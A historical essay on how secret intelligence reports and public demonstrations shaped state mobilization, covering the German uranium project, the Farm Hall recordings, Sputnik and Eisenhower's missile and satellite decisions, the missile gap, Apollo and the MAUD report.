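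The American crash programme cost about $1.8 billion in its first three years. Before it began, the American government had spent less than a hundredth of that, and American scientists were not obviously ahead on reactors. Kant judges that the German work was at a similar level in the spring of 1942, and the Leipzig group measured neutron multiplication a month before the physicist Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did. Neither country yet had a working reactor or bomb. The large difference in spending came after the two governments made opposite decisions on fairly similar scientific evidence.

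Afterwards the German project remained exploratory, though it had influential patrons. Albert Vögler, the industrialist who headed the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, wrote to Heisenberg in 1944 that Speer asked him about the work whenever they met. That April, Vögler asked whether the experiments had brought "energy bombs" any closer, but no reply survives. Heisenberg's institute had 55 staff in 1944, including cleaners and a caretaker. Allied sabotage and bombing repeatedly interrupted the supply of heavy water from Norway. The last experiment, in a rock cellar at Haigerloch in early 1945, came close to a self-sustaining chain reaction but did not achieve one.

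### What Germany knew about the American project

Most of what German scientists knew about American work came from journals, letters and newspapers. After visiting Copenhagen in March 1941, Weizsäcker reported that Danish physicists knew Fermi had begun research on nuclear energy, but that no clear news had come from America since. He photographed the most important articles in the American journal *Physical Review* and arranged for the German legation to copy later issues. In September he sent the army information from a Swedish newspaper about an Allied bomb project, and warned the education ministry that the Americans were ahead in nuclear physics.

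Scientists cited American research when they asked for support. Heisenberg told his February audience that the Americans seemed to be pursuing isotope separation with special emphasis. In June he told Speer's group that many of the best American laboratories were working on the problem and that Germany could therefore hardly abandon it. His listeners had reason to discount such claims, since he was asking them for money. The army's own assessment that no country could finish a bomb before the war ended also made American activity seem less urgent.

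German officials asked about an American bomb in 1944. Heisenberg recalled a man from the Foreign Office telling him that the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden unless Germany surrendered soon. He answered "with complete conviction" that this was not possible. He also recalled a senior SS official asking him in July 1944 whether the Americans could make an atomic bomb, and replying that they certainly could, because they worked better and faster than the Germans. The two answers are compatible if he thought that America could make a bomb eventually but not soon. Both accounts come from his memory a year later, and one of them flatters him. They suggest that the state relied on a German physicist's opinion to judge a report about a rival, much as Beria relied on Kurchatov, although Kurchatov had far more information.

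The Germans therefore missed the most important news, which was that the Allies had built a critical reactor. According to Heisenberg and Cassidy, the physicists who had fled to southern Germany were still working day and night to build their own in 1945, almost two and a half years later. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an American mission to find the German bomb, questioned Heisenberg and found that the Germans thought they were ahead.

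### The Farm Hall recordings

From July 1945 the Allies held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. The group included Heisenberg, Weizsäcker, Diebner, Harteck and Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of fission. Shortly before dinner on 6 August, the British officer in charge told Hahn that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb, and Hahn told the others at the table.

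Heisenberg said, "I don't believe a word of the whole thing." Weizsäcker did not think the bomb had anything to do with uranium, and Hahn said he had not expected one for another twenty years. They accepted the news only after the nine o'clock broadcast gave details of the effort. Heisenberg said 180,000 people had worked on it. Harteck said this was a hundred times more than the Germans had had. Heisenberg doubted that they would have had "the moral courage" in 1942 to recommend employing 120,000 men.

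That evening Heisenberg explained to Hahn how such a bomb might work, and his method gave a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain an explosive chain reaction, of several tonnes. He assumed that each fission leads to two more, so that 80 doublings split 2⁸⁰ nuclei, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium. Each neutron travels about 6 centimetres in a random direction before it causes another fission. After *n* random steps, the typical distance from the starting point is √*n* times the length of a step, so 80 steps give

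√80 × 6 cm ≈ 54 cm.

A uranium sphere of that radius weighs more than 12 tonnes. The estimate is too high because it requires the sphere to contain the whole 80-step walk. A chain reaction can grow even if many neutrons escape, as long as the rest cause more fissions in each generation than in the one before. In a lecture to his colleagues on 14 August, Heisenberg calculated the critical radius properly and got 6.2 centimetres. A sphere of that size weighs about 19 kilograms.

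The transcripts need careful reading because they are translated and selective. Europhysics News (2007) notes that the British translated the recordings into English on the spot and sent them to a few senior officials. Even the German edition is a translation back from English. The officer in charge also chose what to report. He gave only extracts from a conversation between Heisenberg and the physicist Walther Gerlach that lasted half the night, and he paraphrased Heisenberg's story about the SS official.

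The men may have been choosing their words. A popular account, Lifehacked's *Operation Epsilon*, quotes one of them dismissing the idea of hidden microphones because the British were "not as cute as all that", so at least one of them had considered the possibility. Gerlach warned that they should not say in front of two Englishmen that they ought to have done more. Within two days the group was drafting a memorandum about its wartime work, which said that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany. Physics Today's *Bomb Apologetics* calls the account they developed self-serving. Their disbelief before nine o'clock is better evidence than their later explanations, because they had not yet accepted that there was anything to explain.

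### Why Germany did not build a bomb

Goudsmit argued in 1947 that the Germans had wanted a bomb but failed to understand how it differed from a reactor. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose made a related case in 1998, that Heisenberg had been satisfied throughout the war with the calculation he gave Hahn, an overestimate that made a uranium bomb look hopeless.

Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, dispute this reading of his 1939 report. There he considered a uranium sphere of radius *R* inside a tamper, a layer that reflects neutrons back, and derived

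*n*′/*n* = 1 / cos(*R*/*l*),

where *n*′ is the number of neutrons escaping each second, *n* is the number that a separate neutron source supplies, and *l* measures how far neutrons diffuse through the material. As *R* approaches (π/2)*l*, the cosine falls to zero and the ratio grows without limit, so the chain reaction no longer needs the source. Rose took *n* to mean neutrons produced inside the uranium and therefore, in their view, misread the formula. They suggest that Heisenberg used the random walk only to explain the idea to Hahn, a chemist.

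This shows only that Heisenberg could have found the right answer in 1939. According to Lifehacked, he admitted to Hahn that he had never worked the figure out properly. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* reports that the physicist Hans Bethe took the episode as proof that Heisenberg had not been working on a bomb at all. Walker believes that somebody in the project calculated the critical mass at least once, though historians have not found the calculation. The army had an estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms in February 1942, so its reason for giving up was not a belief that a bomb needed tonnes of uranium-235.

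Weizsäcker offered a different explanation on the night of Hiroshima, saying that the physicists had not wanted to succeed "on principle". Hahn replied that he did not believe it, and Erich Bagge, another of the ten, later called the claim absurd as a description of them all. Max von Laue, who was at Farm Hall but had not worked on uranium, wrote in 1959 that this version had developed in conversations over meals and that he had heard no ethical arguments there. The journalist Thomas Powers went further, arguing in 1993 that Heisenberg had "killed" the project. His evidence includes a message, which reached America in April 1941, that Heisenberg was delaying the work as much as he could.

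Walker finds no sign of such delay in the records, but he does find growing ambivalence. From late August 1941 the word "bomb" almost disappears from the institute's official papers, and by 1943 Heisenberg was lecturing on nuclear energy without mentioning explosives. Others were keener, and Walker accepts the historian Rainer Karlsch's claim that Diebner's group built and tested what it thought was a small nuclear weapon in the last months of the war, though he notes that nobody has established whether the device produced any nuclear reactions. Reluctance may explain why Heisenberg stopped promoting a bomb, but it does not explain the army's decision, because Heisenberg described nuclear explosives most vividly in February 1942, just when the army was withdrawing.

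Fear of failure may have mattered more to German physicists than conscience. Bagge said that if Germany had spent 10 billion marks without success, "all physicists would have had their heads cut off". That fear would have given them good reason to promise a reactor and be vague about a bomb.

Walker himself thinks that the scientists were neither resisters nor incompetents, and that officials made a reasonable choice not to begin industrial production. The dates support him. Three to five years from June 1942 would have been June 1945 to June 1947, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States needed almost three years from the start of its crash programme to its first test, although it had far greater resources and was not being bombed. Weizsäcker speculated that an earlier start might have produced a German bomb by the winter of 1944, but also said that the Allies would have destroyed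 the factories. The army was right that a bomb would not decide the war in Europe, but only by a few months, and it had no good information about how fast the American project was progressing.

### A case without a demonstration

Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first atomic test, so nobody can say how its government would have responded to one. The case can test only the first half of the pattern, that secret reports fail to bring about a crash programme. It fits that half, but German officials acted on what their experts told them, which was that a bomb was possible but would take years. The case therefore does not show leaders ignoring a warning until they saw proof. Better proof that a bomb could work would not have addressed their concern about time, but reliable news of American progress might have, by showing that a rival could finish sooner than they thought.

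The Farm Hall transcripts show how a demonstration affected individual scientists. Heisenberg had not produced a theory of the bomb in almost six years on the uranium project, yet he presented one eight days after Hiroshima. By then he knew that an aircraft had carried the weapon, which made a core of several tonnes unlikely. He also had little else to do, and no government was asking him to build anything.

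## American intelligence on Soviet rockets, and Sputnik

In the three years before Sputnik, American officials received secret warnings of a Soviet satellite and secret assessments of the intercontinental missile. In 1955 President Eisenhower gave the American missile top priority but let the satellite program proceed slowly. He had heard the arguments for both within months of each other, from many of the same people, before either country had built an intercontinental missile or a satellite. Secrecy alone therefore cannot explain why he hurried only the missile.

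### The satellite warnings, 1954 to 1957

In a September 1954 memo, Richard Bissell, an assistant to the director of the CIA, told the agency's deputy director that a small satellite was almost certainly feasible within three years, and that the United States and the Soviet Union were about equally capable of launching one. He wanted the United States to go first, and warned that a Soviet capability would seriously threaten national security if the country had not prepared for it. In a second memo, in April 1955, he complained that the Pentagon was moving towards a decision at a rate "little better than glacial". Ryan and Keeley quote both memos in their history of the warnings, published in a CIA journal.

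In May 1955 officials put the argument about prestige into NSC 5520, a policy paper for the National Security Council, Eisenhower's main committee on foreign and defence policy. The paper survives with a later memorandum, the National Security Council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957). NSC 5520 stated that the country that launched a satellite first would gain "considerable prestige and psychological benefits". It added that other governments would see the connection with intercontinental missiles, and that a Soviet success might weaken their will to resist Communist threats. Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's special assistants, wrote the same month that this was a race the country must not lose.

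The drafters nevertheless proposed a small programme to launch a satellite of 5 to 10 pounds by 1958, for about $20 million, on condition that it did not materially delay other major defence work. The Council approved it on 26 May. At the end of July the White House press secretary announced it, in *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (1955), as a contribution to the International Geophysical Year, an 18-month programme of research on the earth beginning in July 1957. The Soviet government soon announced the same intention. That autumn the administration chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which still needed two new stages, over an Army proposal that used the existing Redstone missile. Vanguard would not be ready before 1958, a year later than the Army's rocket.

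American analysts then followed the Soviet programme closely. Ryan and Keeley's record gives this sequence:

| Date | Judgement or report |
|---|---|
| December 1955 | A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint judgement of the intelligence agencies: a satellite with few instruments possible by 1958 |
| January 1956 | The CIA's scientific office: possible in late 1956 or early 1957 if Moscow spared no cost |
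| March 1957 | A second NIE: possible in 1957, with a major effort to be first |
| April 1957 | A CIA weekly summary: signs of preparation for an ICBM test or a satellite |
| 5 July 1957 | Allen Dulles, the CIA's director: too little evidence to say when a launch was probable |
| 17 July 1957 | A Soviet scientist's remark to a colleague: September or October |
| 30 September 1957 | Another Soviet scientist's remark: the satellite still undergoing tests |

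The estimates were right about the year in which the Soviet Union could launch a satellite, but a CIA review in 1958 conceded that the agency "had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite". Its analysts had trouble telling a satellite launch from a missile test, because the same rocket would be used for both, and in 1956 they expected the launch to come from the wrong test range. On 10 May 1957 Dulles decided at the last minute to brief Eisenhower on photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane. They showed activity at a second range, Tyuratam, that some analysts linked to a satellite launch, and Sputnik took off from there five months later.

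### The missile decision of 1955

Early designs for an intercontinental missile needed a huge rocket because atomic warheads were heavy. By 1954 American scientists understood how to get a very large explosion from a light thermonuclear warhead, so the missile could be smaller and less accurate. A committee under the mathematician John von Neumann recognized this, and the Air Force gave the Atlas missile high priority that year. A 1960 official review, available from NASA, describes how Atlas shrank from seven engines to five and then three.

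A panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, delivered the second assessment in February 1955. Bowie (1955) reminded the acting Secretary of State, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Policy Planning Staff*, that the panel wanted the government to recognise the missile as "a nationally supported effort of highest priority". The National Security Council (1955) discussed the report on 4 August.

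Eisenhower was in Denver when the National Security Council (1955) discussed the missile again on 8 September, so Vice President Richard Nixon presided. The discussion relied on forecasts. Von Neumann said there was no evidence that the Soviet Union had a thermonuclear warhead for a missile, but that the United States had to assume it would have one within two or three years. Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, thought the Soviets were unlikely to have enough accurate missiles before 1960 to destroy American bombers on the ground.

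Herbert Hoover Jr., the acting Secretary of State, argued hardest for speed. If the Soviets showed the world an ICBM first, he said, allies would doubt American protection and neutralism would spread. He wanted the government to treat the missile like the Manhattan Project and try every route, even if some of the money was wasted. Nixon took up the point and proposed getting an experimental missile quickly, without waiting for a finished weapon, so that people abroad would believe the United States had one. Two years before Sputnik, the Council was already considering how a Soviet demonstration would affect American alliances, and it asked the State Department to study the question.

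The Council spent much of the meeting debating one word. Hoover wanted the programme to proceed with "all possible speed". George Humphrey, the Treasury Secretary, preferred "all practicable speed" and called this the difference between a sensible approach and a crash approach. The Council kept "practicable". But the text that Eisenhower approved five days later called for "maximum urgency" and placed research and development on the ICBM "above all others", according to the CIA's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile (IRBM) Programs* (1960), a compilation of the Council's decisions. The second phrase mattered because, by Hoover's count, about 100 defence projects already held the highest priority.

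Eisenhower still refused to call the missile effort a crash programme. Two senators had written to him asking for one, and he told Nixon that he did not want a Manhattan-type project. He thought that going beyond the proposed priority would reduce flexibility and might even delay the missile.

The spending was nevertheless very large. In his State of the Union address of January 1958, Eisenhower said the government had recently been spending only about $1 million a year on long-range ballistic missiles, and spent more than $1 billion in 1957. Adjusted for inflation, that is close to the Manhattan Project's average annual cost during its three crash years. The government also paid for alternatives. Backup components for Atlas became a second ICBM, Titan, and the government developed two medium-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, at the same time. After Sputnik, Eisenhower told the National Security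 Council (1957) that the country had made no all-out effort on ballistic missiles until Killian's panel reported.

Secret assessments were therefore enough to produce something near a crash programme without any Soviet demonstration. But they were stronger evidence than a spy's report, because the United States had exploded thermonuclear devices of its own and its scientists did not have to trust anyone else's account of the most important component. The remaining doubts were about engineering and cost.

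### Why Eisenhower did not hurry the satellite

Concern for prestige could influence Eisenhower when a weapon was involved. In December 1955 he gave medium-range missiles the same priority as the ICBM, citing their "political and psychological impact" on the world. He valued the satellite much less. In May 1956 he told the Council that he had not been "notably enthusiastic" about it at first, but that the government could no longer back out.

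By the following spring, the satellite programme's estimated cost had risen from $15–20 million to $110 million. The National Security Council (1957) discussed the increase on 10 May, the same day as Dulles's briefing about Tyuratam. Eisenhower was annoyed that scientists were trying to "gold-plate" the satellite with instruments before anyone had proved that it could orbit. He said that national prestige depended on getting a satellite up, not on what it carried. Charles Wilson, the Defense Secretary, complained that the programme had "too many promoters and no bankers". Dulles warned that if the Soviets succeeded and the United States did not try, Moscow could boast that its scientists were superior. The Council decided to finish the programme on its existing scale and told the scientists to look for savings.

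Eisenhower also wanted to keep the satellite project separate from the missile programme. Launching a satellite on a military rocket might have slowed weapons development and exposed secret technology. After Sputnik, he said that merging the two efforts could already have put an American satellite into orbit, but would have harmed both science and military progress.

A further reason was legal. Eisenhower hoped to send reconnaissance satellites over the Soviet Union one day, and he needed other governments to accept that satellites could pass over any country without permission. A peaceful scientific satellite could help set that precedent, so NSC 5520 ruled out any arrangement that implied a need for prior consent. Historians still disagree about how much this influenced the decision. Six days after Sputnik, Quarles told the Council that the Soviets had "proved very helpful", because their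 satellite had crossed almost every country and no government had protested. The United States therefore benefited from launching second, but the minutes contain no evidence that Eisenhower had planned to do so.

None of these reasons depended on doubting that the Soviets could launch a satellite. Herbert Scoville, who headed the CIA's scientific intelligence office, said in 1961 that his analysts had guessed right without hard facts, and that facts would have made their warnings more credible. Ryan and Keeley doubt that better evidence would have changed Eisenhower's approach. The minutes of May 1957 support their view, since Eisenhower and his advisers argued about money and instruments, and nobody questioned whether the Soviets could launch a satellite. He acted on the missile because he thought being second would be dangerous, but he thought being second with a satellite would matter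 little.

### August 1957

Even the missile programmes faced cuts that summer. In June Eisenhower told the National Security Council that the need for a sound economy limited defence spending. On 5 August he approved Wilson's proposals to combine Thor and Jupiter into one programme, build only the missiles needed for tests, and eliminate most overtime on the two. Atlas kept its priority, but Titan lost some. According to the Council's record of the discussion, Dulles said he had no evidence of anything new or dramatic in the Soviet missile programme.

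Sixteen days later the Soviet Union successfully flew its R-7 rocket from Tyuratam, and on 26 August it announced an ICBM. A congressional subcommittee on atomic weapons asked the CIA for a briefing within three days. Charles Cabell, the agency's deputy director, could say only that the available intelligence neither confirmed nor disproved the claim. The CIA's compilation records no change to the August spending cuts before Sputnik. Eisenhower had given the ICBM priority over all other weapons, but the unverified Soviet announcement did not persuade him to restore overtime.

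### How far to trust the CIA's account

Most of the evidence for the warnings comes from the CIA, which gave them. Ryan was a CIA analyst and Keeley a member of its history staff, and the agency released a collection of documents to accompany their article. Vince Houghton, an intelligence historian who was then curator of the International Spy Museum, said in Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* that he was somewhat sceptical because such documents sometimes serve to protect an agency's reputation. He also disliked the portrayal of Eisenhower as unconcerned. He thought Eisenhower cared as much as anyone but understood why the Soviets had launched a satellite first, and that this may have blinded him to the public relations.

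The CIA overstates parts of its case. Its web page on the collection claims, without citing a document, that its scientific office reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. Ryan and Keeley's account is more cautious. They describe an article of 27 June whose authors hedged about Soviet statements, and a letter of 5 July in which Dulles said that the evidence would not support a forecast of the date. After the launch, Dulles told the Council that his analysts had expected the Soviets to be capable of it "any time after November 1957". If the minutes record his words correctly, Sputnik went up a month earlier than the analysts had expected to be possible.

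Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, claimed years later that by May 1957 her unit knew Sputnik would be launched between 20 September and 4 October. She said the colonel who headed the relevant committee refused to circulate this because he did not believe anything the Soviets said publicly. Ryan and Keeley could find no report of such a date from before July. If Page was right, the agency had tactical warning and its own officer kept it from policymakers.

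The central claim rests instead on NSC 5520 and the minutes of May 1957, which are National Security Council records made before Sputnik. They show that Eisenhower heard the argument about prestige from several departments. They also partly resolve Houghton's uncertainty about whether Eisenhower grasped the propaganda value of a first launch. He understood the argument well enough to use it against expensive instruments, but he seems to have underestimated how large the effect would be.

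### The first weeks after Sputnik

Eisenhower at first defended his plan. On 8 October he asked his advisers why the United States had not launched a satellite first. They told him it could have done so months earlier, but officials had wanted to keep military and civilian rockets apart, and he seemed satisfied. The next day a reporter asked what he would do about the satellite and the reported ICBM. Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that the two were "related only indirectly", although the policy paper he had approved in 1955 called the relationship "unmistakable".

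At the Council on 10 October, Eisenhower told everyone to say that the government had a good plan and would stick to it. Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, agreed, because he feared that American scientists would race to do everything before the Russians. Arthur Larson, the head of the government's information agency, was less sure. He asked whether anybody had plans to be first with the next breakthrough, such as a manned satellite or a trip to the moon. Eisenhower answered that the country could not possibly try to outdo the Russians in every field.

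The officials had still learned from Sputnik that, as Deputy Secretary of Defense Quarles put it, Soviet long-range rocketry was more advanced than they had believed. The satellite was also at least 18 times as heavy as the one in NSC 5520. Eisenhower passed on a report that somebody had misplaced a decimal point in the weight, but no one on the Council wanted to question the figure.

Reactions abroad were uneasy, though milder than Hoover had predicted in 1955. Christian Herter, the acting Secretary of State, called the first reports "pretty somber" but said that allies had been fairly firm, though they wanted reassurance. Harold Stassen, the president's adviser on disarmament, thought diplomats at the United Nations were already calming down. A week later, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) was gloomier, concluding that American prestige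 had suffered a severe blow, that Soviet propaganda had become more credible, and that allies worried about the military balance.

At home, the first criticism came from Congress and the press. By 6 October the New York Times was reporting congressmen's complaints about the August cuts in missile spending, which had already become a political liability. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who had long argued that the Soviets were ahead, wanted a special session and a "missile Czar". Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened an inquiry into the missile programme. The timing suited the Democrats as the opposition party, and Eisenhower's best evidence against their criticism was secret. In November Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but Eisenhower declined.

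Eisenhower began to change course in October 1957. He let both the Thor and Jupiter missiles continue until one of them flew successfully, and asked the Defense Department to keep studying a single organisation for missiles like the wartime Manhattan District. But the cabinet minutes of 18 October, held by the Eisenhower Foundation (1957), still gave March 1958 as the date for the main American satellite. After the Soviets launched the much heavier Sputnik 2 on 3 November, the Defense Department told the Army to prepare its own rocket. The Army put Explorer 1 into orbit 84 days later, on 31 January 1958, which confirms that the country could have gone faster and had chosen not to.

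Publicity now also worked against the government. On 5 December the National Security Council (1957) argued over the practice of announcing launch attempts in advance. George Allen, Larson's successor, wanted no further announcements until a satellite was in orbit. The next day Vanguard rose a few feet in front of television cameras and exploded.

### Whether the public panicked

American alarm over Sputnik was not immediate, although most popular accounts describe a national panic. American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*, a NASA history, describes a furor that built over several days as commentators worked out what the launch meant for national security. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* likewise reports that the American reaction resembled the muted Soviet one in significant ways. Some newspapers and magazines did try to start a panic. According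 to American Heritage, Life magazine presented "The Case for Being Panicky".

Michael Neufeld, a space historian at the Smithsonian Institution, says in an article carried by Bunk that polls showed fairly little concern at first and a lot of admiration for the Soviet achievement. Gallup found soon afterwards that half of Americans believed the Soviets were ahead in missiles and long-range rockets, but people could believe this without being frightened. The belief was also reasonable, since outside experts who reviewed the CIA's estimates after Sputnik thought the United States lagged the Soviets by two to three years in ballistic missile experience.

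Congress may have felt pressure that the polls did not show. A 1958 paper on American attitudes to space, available from NASA, gives the example of the 1953 to 1955 tariff debates, when polls found a majority for freer trade but 90 per cent of letters to Congress on the subject favoured protection. A politician reading his mail and the newspapers in late 1957 could similarly have concluded that the country was in uproar. On this evidence, publicity worked mainly through journalists, opposition senators and supporters of the armed services, who made it politically damaging for the president to stay calm.

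### New agencies and larger budgets

The government took most of its visible steps within a year:

| Date | Step | Money or scale |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 1957 | Killian's appointment as full-time science adviser | No programme of his own |
| January 1958 | Request to Congress for extra defence money | About $1.3 billion |
| 24 January 1958 | Satellites on the top-priority list with missiles | Seven entries on the list |
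| 7 February 1958 | The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), to manage military space and other advanced research | Control of the services' main space projects |
| 29 July 1958 | The act creating NASA, the civilian space agency | Spending of $145 million in fiscal 1959 and $401 million in 1960 |
| 2 September 1958 | The National Defense Education Act, for loans and for teaching science, mathematics and languages | About $1 billion over four years |
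| December 1958 | A larger planned ICBM force | From 13 squadrons to 20 |
| January 1960 | A further increase | From 20 squadrons to 27 |

Several of these changes would probably not have happened so soon without Sputnik. An archivist's note in the National Archives' *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* (1957) traces both the space act and the education act to concern about competition with the Soviet Union in high technology. The clearest change was in the status of the American satellite, which NSC 5520 had required to give way to the missiles. A January 1958 decision, which Gleason recorded in *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting*, set aside that requirement. Titan also recovered the priority it had lost in August.

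The missile programme was already large before Sputnik. Cutler (1958), in *Briefing Note for the 353d NSC Meeting by Cutler*, reminded the National Security Council that Eisenhower had first given the ICBM highest priority in September 1955, and that the Defense Department had described 41 different missiles to the Council in July 1957. Sputnik increased the number of weapons the government planned to buy and protected them from cuts.

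### Whether this was full mobilization

The response fell short of a crash programme. The new top priority covered seven entries in no particular order, two of them for satellites, so none had the claim on resources that the ICBM alone had received in 1955. Cost also still mattered. In 1959 Eisenhower told the Council to make all feasible efforts to reduce the cost of the liquid-fuelled ICBMs, especially their bases. The President's Science Advisory Committee was cautious about space, and its *Introduction to Outer Space* (March 1958) recommended a measured pace.

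After Sputnik, Eisenhower mostly moved money and authority towards missiles, space and science while continuing to hold down the total budget. In the federal budget tables, national defence spending rose from $45.4 billion in fiscal 1957 to $48.1 billion in 1960, about as much as prices did. By contrast, it had almost quadrupled in the three years after North Korea invaded the South in 1950. The National Science Foundation's budget grew much faster than defence spending after Sputnik, but only to about $134 million in 1959.

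Eisenhower also rejected most of a detailed plan for a much bigger response. In the spring of 1957 he had asked a panel, usually called the Gaither committee after its first chairman, to study civil defence. The panel widened its study to the whole nuclear balance and reported secretly on 7 November, four days after Sputnik 2. It warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on their bases, and it proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it for fallout shelters. Newspapers obtained the main conclusions in December, and the State Department's list of documents shows that the National Security Council was still taking briefings on the report in January. Eisenhower accepted some measures to protect the bombers but never built the shelters. He thought the rest of the plan unnecessary and unaffordable, despite public proof of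 Soviet rockets, the panel's alarming report and a hostile Congress.

### The missile gap

The squadron increases of 1958 and 1960 were partly a response to the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, many more ICBMs than the United States. American estimates in 1958 held that the Soviets could have as many as 500 by 1961 or 1962. In September 1961 a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

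Sputnik encouraged Americans to overestimate the Soviet missile force. It showed publicly that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but not how many missiles the country was building. Counting them required secret intelligence, which was still poor, and the U-2 had photographed only some of the country. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, hinted that he had more missiles than he did. John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against the Republicans in his 1960 presidential campaign.

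The government hurried to develop a reconnaissance satellite after Sputnik, and the secret intelligence it gathered eventually corrected the error. In February 1958 Killian and Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, brought Eisenhower a proposal for a satellite that would photograph the ground and eject its film in a capsule. The Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958) describes a craft that would circle the earth three times and send no signals, so that it could stay secret. The first capsule with film came back in August 1960, and photographs from later flights helped show how few launchers the Soviet Union had.

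### Apollo

The American space programme became a crash programme only in 1961. Eisenhower had continued to resist one, and when his advisers estimated in December 1960 that landing a man on the moon would cost $26 billion to $38 billion, he refused to pay for it. In his first budget review, in March 1961, Kennedy also put off a decision on Apollo, the proposed lunar spacecraft.

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the earth, and days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba collapsed at the Bay of Pigs. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a crewed moon landing before the end of the decade. NASA's annual spending rose from $744 million in fiscal 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, and the moon programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak. Larson had raised the same goal three and a half years earlier, six days after Sputnik.

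Apollo is the best American example for the claim about demonstrations, but it was Gagarin's flight that triggered it, around the time a new president suffered a humiliation abroad. American engineers learned little from the flight about whether a moon landing was possible. NASA was already preparing to put its own astronauts into space, and Alan Shepard made a short suborbital flight on 5 May. But Kennedy now thought he had more to lose by coming second again than he had in March.

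## Cases that do not fit the pattern

Hiroshima and Sputnik became the standard examples because a large government response followed each. Choosing cases by their outcome makes the claim that public demonstrations trigger mobilization look stronger than it is. Social scientists call this error selecting on the dependent variable. A researcher picks cases in which the outcome occurred and looks back for a cause, but never examines cases in which the same cause had no effect or something else produced the outcome.

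### The problem with famous cases

A hypothetical example shows how knowing only the public cases can mislead. Suppose that governments receive 200 secret reports about new technologies and mobilize after 20 of them, and see 10 public demonstrations and mobilize after 4. A demonstration is then four times as likely as a report to lead to mobilization, but reports account for 20 of the 24 mobilizations. A historian who knows only the four public episodes will find a demonstration before each one. He will probably also find earlier reports that nobody acted on, because reports are common and usually come first. He may then wrongly conclude that governments respond only to demonstrations.

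Secrecy adds to the problem, because a government that acts on a secret report usually hides what it is doing. The sample also lacks the quiet successes that Grabo described. As Gordin notes, the American government announced China's first atomic test in 1964 a few weeks in advance, but that success is much less famous than the failure to foresee the first Soviet test.

Comparing intelligence reports with demonstrations can also mislead because they come at different stages of a technology's development. Reports tend to come early, when the technology is uncertain and expensive. A demonstration comes only after somebody has solved the main problems, so a government that mobilizes then may be responding partly to a lower cost or a better chance of success.

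The five cases below were chosen because they seem to conflict with the claim, so they are not a random sample either. They can be used to refute a rule, but not to estimate how often governments respond to reports or demonstrations.

### The MAUD report and the fear of a German bomb

The American government first funded uranium research in February 1940, with $6,000. Private foundations financed most of the work that year. In the spring of 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who organised the government's wartime science, asked the National Academy of Sciences whether uranium could matter in the coming war. The answers disappointed him, according to the official history *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010). A panel under the physicist Arthur Compton reported in May that a bomb was possible at some indefinite date, but not before 1945. In July a second panel could promise no immediate applications.

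A few days later Bush received a draft of the MAUD report through his liaison office in London. This second route mattered because the head of the Uranium Committee had filed the British findings away. The British scientists thought that a uranium bomb could be ready in about two years and that existing aircraft could carry it.

The MAUD committee also addressed how a chain reaction could run fast enough for a bomb, which Compton's panel had not done. A reaction that depends on slow neutrons develops too gradually, because the metal blows itself apart before much of it has split. The committee argued that pure uranium-235 would sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons. This was a calculation that nobody had enough uranium-235 to test, although the Nuclear Museum calls the report "the proof" that Bush had been waiting for.

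Bush asked Compton to check the British figures and went to Roosevelt on 9 October without waiting for the result. Roosevelt told him to move as quickly as possible, but not to begin production without further permission. On 6 November Compton's panel confirmed the main British conclusions. It estimated the cost of separating enough uranium at $50 million to $100 million. It put the critical mass between 2 and 100 kilograms, much the same range as in the German army's review three months later.

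By Ord's figures, separation cost about $1.1 billion, more than ten times the American panel's upper estimate. Roosevelt approved a series of steps, and the early ones were inexpensive. Because the estimate was so low, he never had to approve the full cost in advance based on a calculation.

Pearl Harbor is the obvious rival explanation, since Japan attacked a month after Compton reported and Roosevelt did not return the report with his approval until 19 January 1942. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* describes a change by that spring from "too little money and no deadlines" to plenty of money and too little time. But Roosevelt had ordered the faster research two months before the attack. He had a project to expand because of the MAUD report, and much of the expansion was due to the war. Pearl Harbor was a public shock, but it demonstrated nothing about uranium,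 so it does not support the strong form of the claim.

In March 1942 this was still an exploratory programme. Bush sent the president a progress report with a list of contracts totalling about $2.6 million. Roosevelt replied two days later that time was "very much of the essence". The crash programme began in September, 14 months after the MAUD report reached Washington and before the first reactor ran in Chicago that December.

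Fear of a German bomb gave the work much of its urgency, although almost no intelligence supported that fear. In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, Bush (1942) told the president that they might be in a race, but that he had "no indication of the status of the enemy program" and had taken no definite steps to find out. The fear was a reasonable inference, since German chemists had discovered fission and the British had learned that a large part of a Berlin institute was working on uranium.

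Germany and the United States each seem to have judged the other by their own forecast. The German army had just ruled out a bomb for either side during the war. Vannevar Bush thought the United States might have one in 1944, so he had to assume that Germany could too.

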